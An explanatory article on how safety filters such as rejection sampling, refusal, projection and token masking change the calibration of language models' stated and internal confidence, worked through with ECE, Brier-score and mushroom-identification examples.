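# How safety filtering distorts a model's calibrated uncertainty

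## Calibration, stated uncertainty and safety filters

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. A weather service is calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which it forecast a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, when a calibrated language model gives answers with 80% confidence, they are right 80% of the time, so a reader can use the confidence to decide which answers to check.

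A safety filter is any mechanism that stops a model from giving outputs its operator judges unsafe, such as instructions for making a weapon. Every filter changes which outputs appear or how probable they are. Because a model's confidence is also a matter of probabilities, a filter could make the model safer but make its confidence a worse guide to whether it is right.

### Measuring calibration

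Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, state the condition formally. Let p_M be the probability that a model M attaches to its own answer being correct. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1,

Pr(the answer is correct | p_M = p) = p

Calibration applies to groups of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so nobody can check a confidence of 0.8 from one question. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026), calibrated predictions show how many events will occur but not which ones.

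Calibration is useful for making decisions. In Höltgen's example, a person loses 1 unit of comfort by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 units by getting caught in the rain without one. This person should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated, no other cut-off does better over the whole run of days. Someone deciding when to double-check a model's answers faces a similar choice, and miscalibrated confidence would put the cut-off in the wrong place.

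The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made it standard for neural networks, taking it from earlier work by Naeini and colleagues. The tester sorts N answers into groups ("bins") of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

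ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here B_m is the m-th bin, acc is the share of correct answers in it and conf is its average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with these results:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.07, where 0 would be perfect. The model is overconfident at the top of its confidence range and underconfident at the bottom. Both raise the ECE, which doesn't show their direction.

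The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If the tester puts all 100 answers into one bin, the average confidence is 0.69, the accuracy is 0.66, and the ECE drops to 0.03, because the two errors partly cancel. Some researchers use bins of equal width and others use bins with equal numbers of answers, so ECE figures from two studies are not always comparable.

A model can have a perfect ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a second model might give the same answers as the first but attach a confidence of 0.66 to every one. It is right 66% of the time, so its ECE is 0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can push its ECE toward zero this way, by predicting its overall accuracy every time.

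The Brier score is harder to game than ECE. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), averaged over all answers, and lower is better. A wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence has a squared difference of 0.81, while one given with 0.3 confidence has 0.09. The model in the table scores 0.207. The model that always reports 0.66 has a better ECE but a worse Brier score, 0.224.

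The reason becomes clear when the Brier score is split into its parts, which Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trace to the meteorologist Allan Murphy's work of 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is calibration error, computed here from the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how much accuracy in each confidence group differs from overall accuracy, so a model scores better when its confidence separates answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. For the model in the table, the sum is 0.007 − 0.024 + 0.224 = 0.207. The constant model has a reliability and resolution of 0, so its sum is 0.224.

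A safety filter could shift a model's stated confidences or flatten them. If it only shifts them, so that answers given with 0.9 confidence are right 80% of the time, a developer can measure the shift and relabel the confidences. If it flattens them, so that the model hedges equally on everything, ECE may still be low, but relabelling can't recover the lost information about which answers are more likely to be right.

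### How a language model produces text

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software then picks a token, often at random in proportion to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a reply of two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.4.

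Developers make these models in stages. In the first, pre-training, they feed the model huge amounts of text and other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, calls the result a base model. A base model that handles text learns only to predict text. Its probabilities directly describe which token would come next in a given kind of writing, and they reflect what is true only to the extent that the writing does.

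An aligned model is a base model with further training to follow instructions and to be helpful and safe. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes two main steps in this training. Developers first train the model on carefully chosen pairs of instructions and responses. They then collect data on which of two replies people prefer, and train the model to produce more replies like the preferred ones.

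Only part of this training concerns safety. It also rewards replies that are clear, polite, well formatted and useful, because people prefer them. The best-known observation in the area, that aligned models tend to be overconfident, comes from comparing base models with aligned ones. That comparison measures the combined effect of the training, so it cannot by itself isolate the effect of the safety part.

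### Where to read a model's confidence

The most direct measure of confidence is the probability of the answer's tokens. In a multiple-choice test, the tester looks at the probability the model gives to a letter such as "B" at the point where the answer should appear. The product of the token probabilities shrinks with every extra token, so for longer answers researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For the two-token reply above, that gives 0.63 rather than 0.4. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several such variants in the literature, all called token confidence.

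Lin and colleagues explain that token probabilities also combine uncertainty about a fact with uncertainty about how to phrase it. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "The capital of France is Paris". All three answers make the same claim, so the claim has a probability of 0.9, even though the most likely wording has only 0.5.

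Repeated sampling avoids this problem. The tester asks the same question many times, groups the replies by meaning and uses the largest group's share of the replies as the confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use a second language model to reduce each reply to a short answer, so that all three of the wordings above count as "Paris". If 8 of 10 replies reduce to "Paris", the confidence is 0.8. The method takes more computation, and with 10 samples it can only return multiples of 0.1. Token probabilities and sample shares both estimate internal confidence, which is the probability of an answer under the model's own output distribution.

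Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses in words or numbers, such as "90%" or "fairly sure". It is the only one of these readings that most users see. But the model generates the "90" like any other token, because it is probable given the preceding text, and nothing in that procedure forces the number to match the probability the model assigns to the answer. A model could answer "Paris" in 6 samples out of 10 and attach "95% sure" each time. Researchers therefore have to test which reading is better calibrated, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask evaluators to state which one they are testing in every evaluation.

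The gap between internal and stated confidence also matters for honesty. Lin and colleagues define an honest model as one that can communicate everything it represents internally and will not misrepresent any of it. Calibration doesn't guarantee honesty, because a model could state calibrated confidence just by imitating a well-calibrated person, whatever its internal state. Stated confidence therefore needs to be compared with accuracy and, separately, with internal confidence. A filter might change how well it matches one but not the other.

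### Where a safety filter acts

A filter can act in four places, which are training, generation, the check on finished output, and refusal.

Developers reward harmless replies and penalise harmful ones during training, or remove dangerous material from the training data. Both methods change the model itself, so they can change its output probabilities for any prompt, including prompts unrelated to harm.

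Filters that act during generation change how tokens are chosen without changing the model. The crudest method, token masking, sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero at each step. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) proposes a subtler method that samples only tokens whose estimated safety is above a threshold the user sets.

An output check examines text the model has already produced, usually with a guard model, a separate model that classifies prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. The system can then withhold a flagged reply or generate a new one. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) describes a version that checks each claim as it appears and goes back to regenerate any the guard model flags. If a system keeps drawing whole replies until one passes, its outputs follow the truncated distribution, which is the model's original distribution with the unsafe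 outputs removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one.

A refusal occurs when the system declines to answer, either because the model learned to do so in training or because a guard model stopped the prompt before it reached the model. Refusals leave no answer to mark right or wrong, so they change which questions can be used to measure calibration.

Commercial systems often combine several safety filters so that one can catch what another misses. This is sensible engineering, but if a finished product's confidence is miscalibrated, an outside researcher usually can't tell which filter is responsible.

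### What "certified safe" means

Most filters come with test results but no guarantee. A system is certified safe if someone has proved, under stated assumptions, an upper bound on the probability of an unsafe output. These proofs vary a good deal in what they cover.

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) bound the probability of each forbidden output for any prompt, including one written by an attacker. For a system that handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year, they target a bound of about one in a billion. This bound applies to each forbidden output separately, so if there were a million of them, their total probability could still be as high as one in a thousand. Because nobody can list all the forbidden outputs, Emde and colleagues check a finite sample.

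Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, study a different quantity, the total probability of harmful output for a given prompt. Kang and colleagues bound the risk as scored by their guard model, at a chosen level of statistical confidence. If the guard model is wrong about what is harmful, their certificate will include the same error.

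So "certified safe" does not mean that harmful output is impossible, that the bound holds for every prompt and every definition of harm, or that the answers are true. The bound is also not a calibrated estimate. An upper bound of 1% is valid whether the real rate is 0.9% or one in a million, but it would be a good forecast only in the first case.

### Calibrated about what, and on which questions?

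People who ask whether safety filtering harms calibration may mean different things, because models estimate the probability of different things. A 20% chance of a flood this year is a forecast about the world, tested against how often floods happen. A 61% chance that the model's own answer to a subtraction problem is correct is an estimate of its accuracy, tested against an answer key. A guard model's 20% chance that a reply is harmful is an estimate of risk, tested against people's judgements of harm, which differ.

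A model's stated confidence can be calibrated for the reply it gives without showing how sure the model is of the answer the user wanted. Suppose a filter stops a model from naming the dose of a drug, and the model replies, with 95% confidence, that the dose depends on the patient's weight. Such replies may well be right 95% of the time, which would make the model calibrated about them, but the user still hasn't learned how sure the model is of the dose.

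The choice of questions matters just as much. Nakkiran and colleagues note that the definition of calibration "depends crucially on the distribution" of questions and answers in the test. In the table, the model's best-calibrated answers are the 30 it gives with 0.6 confidence. If a filter refuses those questions, the ECE rises from 0.07 to 0.10, although the remaining 70 answers and their confidences are unchanged. If the filter instead refuses the 50 most confident answers, the ECE falls to 0.04, and the filter seems to improve the model.

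A fair test therefore has to compare the same model with and without the filter, using the same measure of confidence, the same outcome that the confidence is about, and the same questions. The test should measure whether the filter widens the gap between the model's confidence and how often the outcome occurs.

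## What happens to probabilities when unsafe answers are removed

If a filter removes whole answers, we can compare the filtered and unfiltered models on paper. Suppose a forager sends a model a photo of a mushroom and asks what it is. The model gives a probability of 0.55 to an edible species, 0.30 to one that mildly upsets the stomach and 0.15 to a poisonous one. Suppose the model is also calibrated, so of every 1,000 mushrooms given these probabilities, 550 are edible, 300 are mildly upsetting and 150 are poisonous. The operator worries that someone will eat a misidentified mushroom, so its filter blocks any answer that names an edible species.

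Removing "edible" answers is a sensible precaution, because a wrong "edible" can kill someone, while a wrong "poisonous" only means they miss a meal. But the system's calibration now depends on what it does instead in the 55% of cases where the model would have answered "edible".

### The truncated distribution

The simplest option is to keep drawing answers until one passes. Let p(y) be the probability of answer y in the unfiltered model, and let Z be the safe mass, the total probability of all the allowed answers. The chance that the first draw is a particular allowed answer y is p(y). The chance that the first draw fails and the second is y is (1 − Z) × p(y), and so on. Adding these up gives

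p(y) × (1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …) = p(y) / Z

The output follows the truncated distribution, q(y) = p(y)/Z for allowed answers and 0 for forbidden ones, where Z is the total probability of the allowed answers. For the mushroom, Z is 0.45, so "mildly upsetting" rises to 0.30/0.45 = 0.667 and "poisonous" to 0.15/0.45 = 0.333. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, note that rejection sampling takes 1/Z draws on average, which is about 2.2 here.

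Truncation doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of allowed answers, because it divides each of them by the same constant, Z. "Mildly upsetting" was twice as probable as "poisonous" before filtering and still is afterward. A tester who only checked how the model ranks the allowed answers would find nothing wrong.

The KL divergence of the truncated distribution from the original also has a simple form. Every allowed answer has q(y)/p(y) = 1/Z, so

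KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) × log(q(y)/p(y)) = −log Z

With natural logarithms, KL(q‖p) is 0.80 for the mushroom example and 0.01 for a filter with Z = 0.99. KL(p‖q) is infinite because q gives zero probability to an answer that has positive probability under p.

The total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any event. Filtering moves a total probability of 1 − Z from the forbidden answers to the allowed ones, so the distance is 1 − Z, or 0.55 for the mushroom.

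Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, fine-tune reasoning models on their own filtered replies, and justify this by proving that the truncated distribution is the smallest possible change in terms of KL divergence. For any distribution r that uses only allowed answers,

KL(r‖p) = −log Z + KL(r‖q)

and the last term is zero only if r is the truncated distribution itself. Splitting the mushroom's probability evenly between the two allowed answers, for example, gives a divergence of 0.86 instead of 0.80. But the proof is about closeness to the model's own distribution, and the truth about mushrooms doesn't enter into it. It can't show that truncation preserves calibration.

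Truncation doesn't preserve calibration. Lee and colleagues show that the model's accuracy can change by at most 1 − Z. An unfiltered model that samples its answers to the mushroom question is right 0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15² = 41.5% of the time, and its average confidence in the sampled answer is also 41.5%. With the filter, its accuracy falls to 0.667 × 0.30 + 0.333 × 0.15 = 25%, while its average confidence rises to 55.6%.

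If the original model is calibrated and the filter leaves the same share of probability, Z, for each question, then an answer with filtered confidence c is right only Z × c of the time. At Z = 0.99, answers with 80% confidence are right 79.2% of the time, a difference too small to notice. At Z = 0.45, they are right 36% of the time.

### Drawing again or refusing

The system could instead refuse whenever the filter blocks an answer. It would then answer "mildly upsetting" 30% of the time and "poisonous" 15% of the time, and refuse 55% of the time. The allowed answers keep their original probabilities, so they match the real frequencies as well as they did before filtering.

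This helps only if the person reading the results counts the refusals. A tester who samples 1,000 replies, discards the 550 refusals and computes shares from the rest gets 0.667 and 0.333 again.

Refusing also reveals more, because a forager who knows the rule can infer from a refusal that the model's answer was "edible", which the operator wanted to hide. This is unavoidable because probabilities must add up to one. If the allowed answers keep their 0.45, the other 0.55 must go to some other response.

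Drawing again can also be impractical. If only one reply in 1,000 would pass, the system needs 1,000 draws on average. Lee and colleagues therefore add an instruction to harmful prompts, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and to refuse it. More replies pass, but the instruction can also change the balance between allowed answers. If a similar instruction made "mildly upsetting" 1.5 times as probable and "poisonous" 3 times as probable, the 2:1 ratio would become 1:1. The ratio stays the same only if the instruction multiplies the probability of every allowed answer by the same factor.

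### Why a rule about speech is not evidence

The truncated distribution is a conditional probability, and conditioning is how Bayesians update their beliefs. It may therefore seem that the filtered model has simply updated on new information. The argument against this goes as follows:

1. The unfiltered probabilities are calibrated, so 15% of mushrooms like this one are poisonous.
2. Drawing again turns the 15% into 33.3%, which is the probability of poison given that the mushroom isn't edible.
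3. Replacing 15% with 33.3% is correct only for someone who has learned that the mushroom isn't edible.
4. The filter's rule was in force before anyone took the photo and would be the same for any mushroom, so nobody learns from it that this one isn't edible.
5. The probability of poison is therefore still 15%, and the filtered model overstates it.

The argument starts from an assumption about the model and a piece of arithmetic, so the real work is in the claims about learning. To check them, it helps to separate two things that have the same probabilities, the mushroom's true species T and the model's sampled answer A. Given the photo, the software picks A with random numbers that have nothing to do with T. Passing the filter is a fact about A, so

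Pr(T is poisonous | A is allowed) = Pr(T is poisonous) = 0.15

Truncation gives Pr(T is poisonous | T is allowed), which is 0.333. This would be the correct probability if the mushroom itself had passed a test, but the safety filter tested only the answer.

Statisticians have long known that conditioning on what someone says can give the wrong probability. Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* discusses a puzzle about three prisoners, two of whom will be executed. Prisoner a doesn't know which two, so his chance of execution is 2/3. He asks the jailer to name one of the *other* prisoners who will die, and the jailer names b. If a conditions only on the fact that b will die, his chance of execution seems to fall to 1/2. But the jailer was never going to name a. If c is to be spared, the jailer has to name b, whereas if a is to be spared, he can name b or c. If he names b half the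 time in that case, Bayes' rule puts a's chance of execution at 2/3, the same as before he asked.

When a listener hears that the truth lies in some set U, conditioning on U works only if the speaker was equally likely to report U whichever member of U is true. This general requirement is called "coarsening at random". It fails in the puzzle because the jailer names b with probability 1/2 in one case and 1 in the other. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) attributes the error to using a set of possibilities too small to represent how the speaker chose what to reveal.

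The mushroom filter's case is worse than the one Grünwald and Halpern describe. They assume that what the listener hears is always true, so b really will die. What the filter lets through may be false, because the mushroom may well be edible.

The truncated distribution describes which answers the system gives, and it doesn't have to represent a belief about mushrooms. A system that names one species without stating its confidence hasn't claimed that the risk of poison is 33.3%. But anyone who uses token probabilities or repeated samples to estimate confidence is reading the distribution as the system's confidence, and so would a forager who asked ten times and counted the answers.

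Of every 1,000 mushrooms, 450 aren't edible, and 150 of those are poisonous. The 33.3% is therefore a calibrated probability that a mushroom is poisonous given that it isn't edible, but it becomes false when the system leaves out that condition.

A filter can distort a model's internal confidence and still leave its stated confidence calibrated. If the unfiltered model would reply "poisonous, 15% sure", the filter lets that reply through. Redrawing rejected answers makes the reply more frequent but doesn't change the stated 15%.

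### When safe answers are more likely to be true

For some constraints, passing the check is evidence that an answer is right. Lipkin and colleagues work on tasks such as writing database queries that have to match the structure of the database. A query that refers to a column that doesn't exist can't be right, so the right answer is always among those that pass, and truncation is a correct update.

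Safety and truth can also be partly correlated. Suppose the photo comes from a wood where, unknown to the model, 90% of the mushrooms that look like this are inedible. If the two inedible species occur in the same ratio as elsewhere, the right probabilities are 0.10 for edible, 0.60 for mildly upsetting and 0.30 for poisonous. Updating each group's total while keeping the ratios within it is called Jeffrey conditioning. The filtered model's 0.333 for poisonous is much closer to the correct 0.30 than the unfiltered model's 0.15.

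Let θ be the share of cases in which the true answer is an allowed one. If the ratios between the allowed answers' probabilities are right, the true probability of an allowed answer y is θ × p(y)/Z. Truncation overstates this by (1 − θ) × p(y)/Z, while the unfiltered model is off by |θ − Z| × p(y)/Z. Truncation is therefore closer to the true probability whenever θ is above (1 + Z)/2, which is 72.5% in the mushroom example.

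For a calibrated model, θ equals Z, so truncation never helps. Truncation can help only if the model gives too much probability to the forbidden answers. For example, a model might give too much probability to dangerous medical myths if it has picked them up from its training text.

A filter against hazardous knowledge has the opposite problem, because it blocks answers that are dangerous because they are true. Suppose a user asks which of two cleaning products gives off a toxic gas when mixed with bleach, and the filter blocks any answer that correctly names a hazardous mixture. Only the wrong answer is left, and truncation raises its probability to 1.

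### Constraints as strong priors

Statisticians face a similar problem when they estimate a quantity that has to obey a constraint, such as a weight that can't be negative. They start from a prior, a probability distribution describing their beliefs before seeing the data, and update it to a posterior. *Posterior Projection for Inference in Constrained Spaces* (Astfalck, Sen and colleagues, 2026) shows that deleting the forbidden region from the posterior gives the same result as deleting it from the prior before updating.

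Deleting an answer at the end therefore has the same effect as ruling it out at the start, and no evidence can reverse that. Suppose the forager sends a perfect photo of a common edible mushroom, and the model gives 0.999 to edible, 0.0007 to mildly upsetting and 0.0003 to poisonous. After truncation removes "edible", the probability of poisonous rises to 30%, so the forager gets nearly the same warning as with the ambiguous photo.

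Truncation can also move the average estimate away from the edge of the allowed region. Suppose the data on a drug give an estimated effect of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, normally distributed, and the statistician rules out negative effects. Truncation removes the negative half of the curve and doubles the rest, so the average estimate rises from 0 to 0.80. An effect of exactly zero gets no probability, although it fits the data best.

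Astfalck and colleagues prefer projection, which moves each forbidden value to the nearest allowed one. In this example, projection puts half of the probability at exactly zero, and the average is 0.40. They prove that projection gives the closest allowed distribution to the original in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move. KL divergence ignores how far apart two outcomes are, so the closest allowed distribution by that measure is a different one.

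Truncation can mislead even when the constraint is true. In *Mass-shifting phenomenon of truncated multivariate normal priors*, Zhou, Ray and colleagues (2020) fitted curves that never go down, such as the response to a rising dose of a drug, using 100 data points and 50 coefficients that could not be negative. The 95% intervals looked reasonable for a curve that rose steadily. But for a curve with a nearly flat stretch, which also satisfied the constraint, the intervals missed the true curve over a substantial part of its range.

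Truncation and correlation caused the bias together, and neither has this effect alone. A flat stretch needs several coefficients close to zero. But when coefficients are positively correlated, requiring all of them to be non-negative pushes each one away from zero, and the push gets stronger as more of them are correlated. More data didn't remove the bias. With 500 data points, it was larger with 250 coefficients than with 50.

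Interval coverage is a form of calibration, since 95% intervals should contain the truth 95% of the time. Astfalck and colleagues measured it in simulations based on a trial of treatments for brain haemorrhage, constraining outcomes to follow the order of the doses. Intervals from a truncated prior contained the true value 88.4% of the time on average, and only 51.3% of the time for the worst of the 20 quantities. Projection reached 95.2%, and its intervals were shorter on the trial data. Some of the gap may come from the software, because the sampling algorithm they used for the truncated version explored the possibilities slowly.

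Projection needs a distance between outcomes, and a language model's answers don't come with one. If the mushrooms are ordered by how harmful they are, the nearest allowed answer to "edible" is "mildly upsetting", whose probability becomes 0.85, while the probability of poison stays at the correct 0.15. But if distance means similarity of appearance, and the edible species looks most like the poisonous one, the probability of poison becomes 0.70.

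Another option is to make forbidden outcomes less probable without excluding them. *Bayesian Constraint Relaxation* (2018) does this for statistical parameters, with a penalty that depends on their distance from the allowed region. For language models, *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* describes several methods that multiply each token's probability by exp(λ × V), where V is the token's estimated safety and λ sets the strength. If we apply that formula to whole answers, with λ = 2, V = 1 for allowed answers and V = 0 for "edible", the system still answers "edible" 14% of the time. As λ grows, the result approaches truncation.

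| Method | Edible | Mildly upsetting | Poisonous | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter (matches the real frequencies) | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Draw again until an answer passes | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Refuse when the filter fires | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Project, with distance as harm | 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Reweight with λ = 2 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0 |

No method that always gives an answer can match the real frequencies. Astfalck and colleagues point out that if the true value lies outside the allowed region, every distribution confined to that region will miss it, however much data there is.

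### How far can a filter move the ECE?

The mushroom filter removes more than half of the probability, but for most questions a filter removes very little. It would be useful to guarantee that a small change to the distribution can only slightly worsen calibration.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, offer a theorem of this kind. For two models, with the KL divergence between them averaged over questions as shown,

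ECE(model 1) − ECE(model 2) ≤ average of 2 × √(2 × KL)

For a truncated model, KL is −log Z, where Z is the share of probability the filter keeps. If the filter removes 1% of the probability, Z is 0.99 and the bound on ECE is 2 × √(2 × 0.01005), or about 0.28. That is a very weak guarantee for so little filtering, because an ECE of 0.28 would be terrible. Once Z falls below about 0.88, the bound is above 1 and therefore useless, since ECE can't exceed 1.

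Much of the bound's looseness comes from the last step of the proof, which converts total variation distance into KL divergence. The step before it bounds the difference by 4 times the total variation distance, which is 4 × (1 − Z) for a truncated model, or 0.04 at Z = 0.99. If the original probabilities match the true frequencies for every question, a direct calculation gives an error of (1 − Z) × Σ q(y)², which is at most 1 − Z.

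| Safe mass Z | Bound from KL | Bound from total variation | Limit if the original is right on every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.09 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.45 | 2.53 | 2.2 | 0.55 |

The actual error for the mushroom is 0.55 × 0.556 = 0.31.

The theorem also depends on its definitions of confidence and calibration error. Wang and colleagues define confidence as the probability of an answer sampled from the model, while most tests use the probability of the model's most likely answer. More seriously, their proof measures the error for each question separately and then averages. Ordinary ECE first groups answers with the same confidence across questions, so errors in opposite directions cancel.

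Ordinary ECE can differ greatly from the error defined in the proof. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to one answer and 0.3 to another on each of many questions, and the 0.7 answer is correct for 70% of them. Its ordinary ECE is 0. But each question has one right answer, with a true probability of 1, so the model's probabilities are wrong on every question, and the error defined in the proof is 0.42.

The theorem is false for the ordinary ECE. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) gives a counterexample, which Gopalan and Hu (2025) also use in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. It has two yes-or-no questions, one with the answer "yes" and the other "no". A model that gives 0.5 to each reply on both questions is right half the time with 0.5 confidence, so its ECE is 0. Moving its probabilities by 0.01 toward the correct answers makes the model slightly better,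 but every reply with 0.51 confidence is now right and every reply with 0.49 confidence is wrong, so the ECE jumps to 0.49. The theorem would limit the rise to 0.04.

Binning helps only if the probabilities happen to fall into the same bin. With 15 equal bins, 0.49 and 0.51 do, and the ECE stays close to 0, but with 10 bins they fall into different ones and the ECE jumps. Such jumps are rare, though. According to *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024), they can happen on a finite set of questions only if the model gives exactly the same probability to several of them. Internal confidences seldom coincide exactly, but stated confidences often do because models tend to use round numbers.

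A sound guarantee does exist for a different measure, the smooth calibration error, which treats confidences of 0.49 and 0.51 as nearly the same instead of sorting them into separate groups. Gopalan and Hu prove that this error changes by at most twice the average change in the model's confidence. Truncation changes the probability of any fixed claim, such as "this mushroom is poisonous", by at most 1 − Z, so a filter with Z = 0.99 on every question can raise the smooth calibration error for such a claim by at most 0.02.

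Wang and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on human preferences between replies. Its calibration error grew as training went on, but grew less when they penalised divergence from the original model more heavily. This fits the idea that staying close to the original model protects calibration. However, they tested how well the model predicted which reply people preferred, not whether its answers were true, and the training covered helpfulness as well as safety.

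### Damage that an average hides

Even a tight bound on the ECE would only limit the average error, and a filter's errors are concentrated in a few topics. Suppose a tester asks 10,000 questions and the filter affects the model's answers to 100 of them. The model is perfectly calibrated on the other 9,900, but its confidence is off by 0.5 on those 100. The ECE is then at most 100/10,000 × 0.5 = 0.005. Changing the number of bins could easily shift the ECE by more than that. The Brier score is no more sensitive, rising by only 0.0025.

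However, the model's confidence is useless to the people who asked those 100 questions. They may also be the people who need it most, because operators filter topics where a wrong answer is dangerous.

Gopalan and Hu give the example of a medical model that is calibrated for patients as a whole but not for the small group with a certain medical history. One remedy is multicalibration, which requires the model to be calibrated within each of many chosen groups. For a safety filter, the natural way to group questions is by Z. A tester could report calibration separately for questions on which the filter removes almost none of the probability, a tenth of it, or half of it.

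This requires an estimate of Z for each question, which a system that draws again after a rejection can get by counting rejections. Lipkin and colleagues give a formula for single tokens that works equally well for whole answers. The system samples until L + 1 answers have passed, counts the rejections n along the way, and estimates Z as L/(n + L). If the tenth answer about the mushroom passes after 12 rejections, L is 9 and the estimate is 9/21 = 0.43, close to the true 0.45.

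The system could also use that number to undo the distortion. Multiplying the filtered probability of 0.333 for poison by the true Z of 0.45 gives back the original 0.15. The forager would then see probabilities that add up to only 0.45, and could guess what the filter had removed.

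## Blocking unsafe words during generation

A filter that checks whole answers can act only after the model finishes one, so the computation is wasted if the answer fails. Many systems therefore check each token as the model generates it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes an early version, a blocklist of words that OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 could not generate.

This method is token masking. At each step, the software does the following:

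1. It gets the model's probability for every token in the vocabulary.
2. It sets the probability of every token that would break the rule to zero.
3. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.
4. It samples a token, adds it to the text and returns to the first step.

Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that masking slowed generation by only 8%. Although masking truncates the distribution at every step, the finished replies don't follow the truncated distribution.

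### Why rescaling at each step goes wrong

In a small example from Dang and colleagues, a model writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and exactly one digit must be 1. The allowed sequences are 001, 010 and 100. They were equally probable before filtering, so the truncated distribution gives each a probability of 1/3.

With masking, the first digit can be 0 or 1, because either can still lead to an allowed sequence, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. After a 1, the other digits have to be 0, so 100 gets probability 1/2. After a 0, the sequences 001 and 010 get 1/4 each.

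The error comes from the first step, which ignores how much of each continuation the filter will block later. After a 0, the unfiltered model would go on to satisfy the rule half the time, but after a 1 it would do so only a quarter of the time. The first digit should therefore be 0 with a probability of 2/3. In general, the correct probability of a next token *a* is proportional to

p(a | text so far) × s(a)

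where s(a) is the chance that the unfiltered model, having added *a*, would finish with an allowed reply. Masking treats s(a) as 1 if any allowed ending exists, however improbable, and as 0 if none does.

The effect on a whole reply follows from this. If Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the total probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step, masking gives a reply y the probability

p(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

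Truncation divides the probability of every allowed reply by the same number, but masking divides it by a number that depends on the reply. This divisor is the product of the probabilities left at each step after the filter removes unsafe tokens. For the reply 100 it is 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and for 001 it is 1 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/2. Replies gain most when the filter removes the most probability during their generation, so masking favours text that begins like forbidden text and then diverges from it.

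*AdapTrack* (Li, Li et al., 2025) gives a severe example of this distortion. A model was asked to complete code that calculates the rank of a matrix. Its first choice, with a probability of 57.44%, was matrix_rank, a function that no longer exists in the current version of the library. Its second choice, at 19.21%, was linalg.matrix_rank, which does exist. But masking made matrix_power the most probable answer, although it does a different calculation and had a probability of only 0.20% before masking.

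The model generates "matrix" first, which the filter allows because some valid names begin with it. The model then gives "rank" a probability of 99.59%, but the filter blocks it. By that point the software can't return to "linalg", so "power" gets most of the probability.

Many banned words consist of several tokens. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) converts a list of bad words into 871 tokens, some of which are bad only in combination with others. Masking can let the first token of a banned word through and block the last, so the model has to finish the word in some other way.

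In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) asked a model to write without a particular vowel and used masking to enforce the ban. The model wrote "investiging" to avoid an "a" and "necktube" to avoid an "i", and sometimes used Cyrillic letters that look like the banned one. If a profanity filter led a model to misspell profanity in the same way, the output would contain no banned words but would still be profane.

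### When the unbiased sampler is less calibrated

Truncating a model's distribution can itself damage calibration. A sampler that reproduces the truncated distribution exactly, which is the goal of researchers who study the bias from masking, may therefore be less well calibrated than masking.

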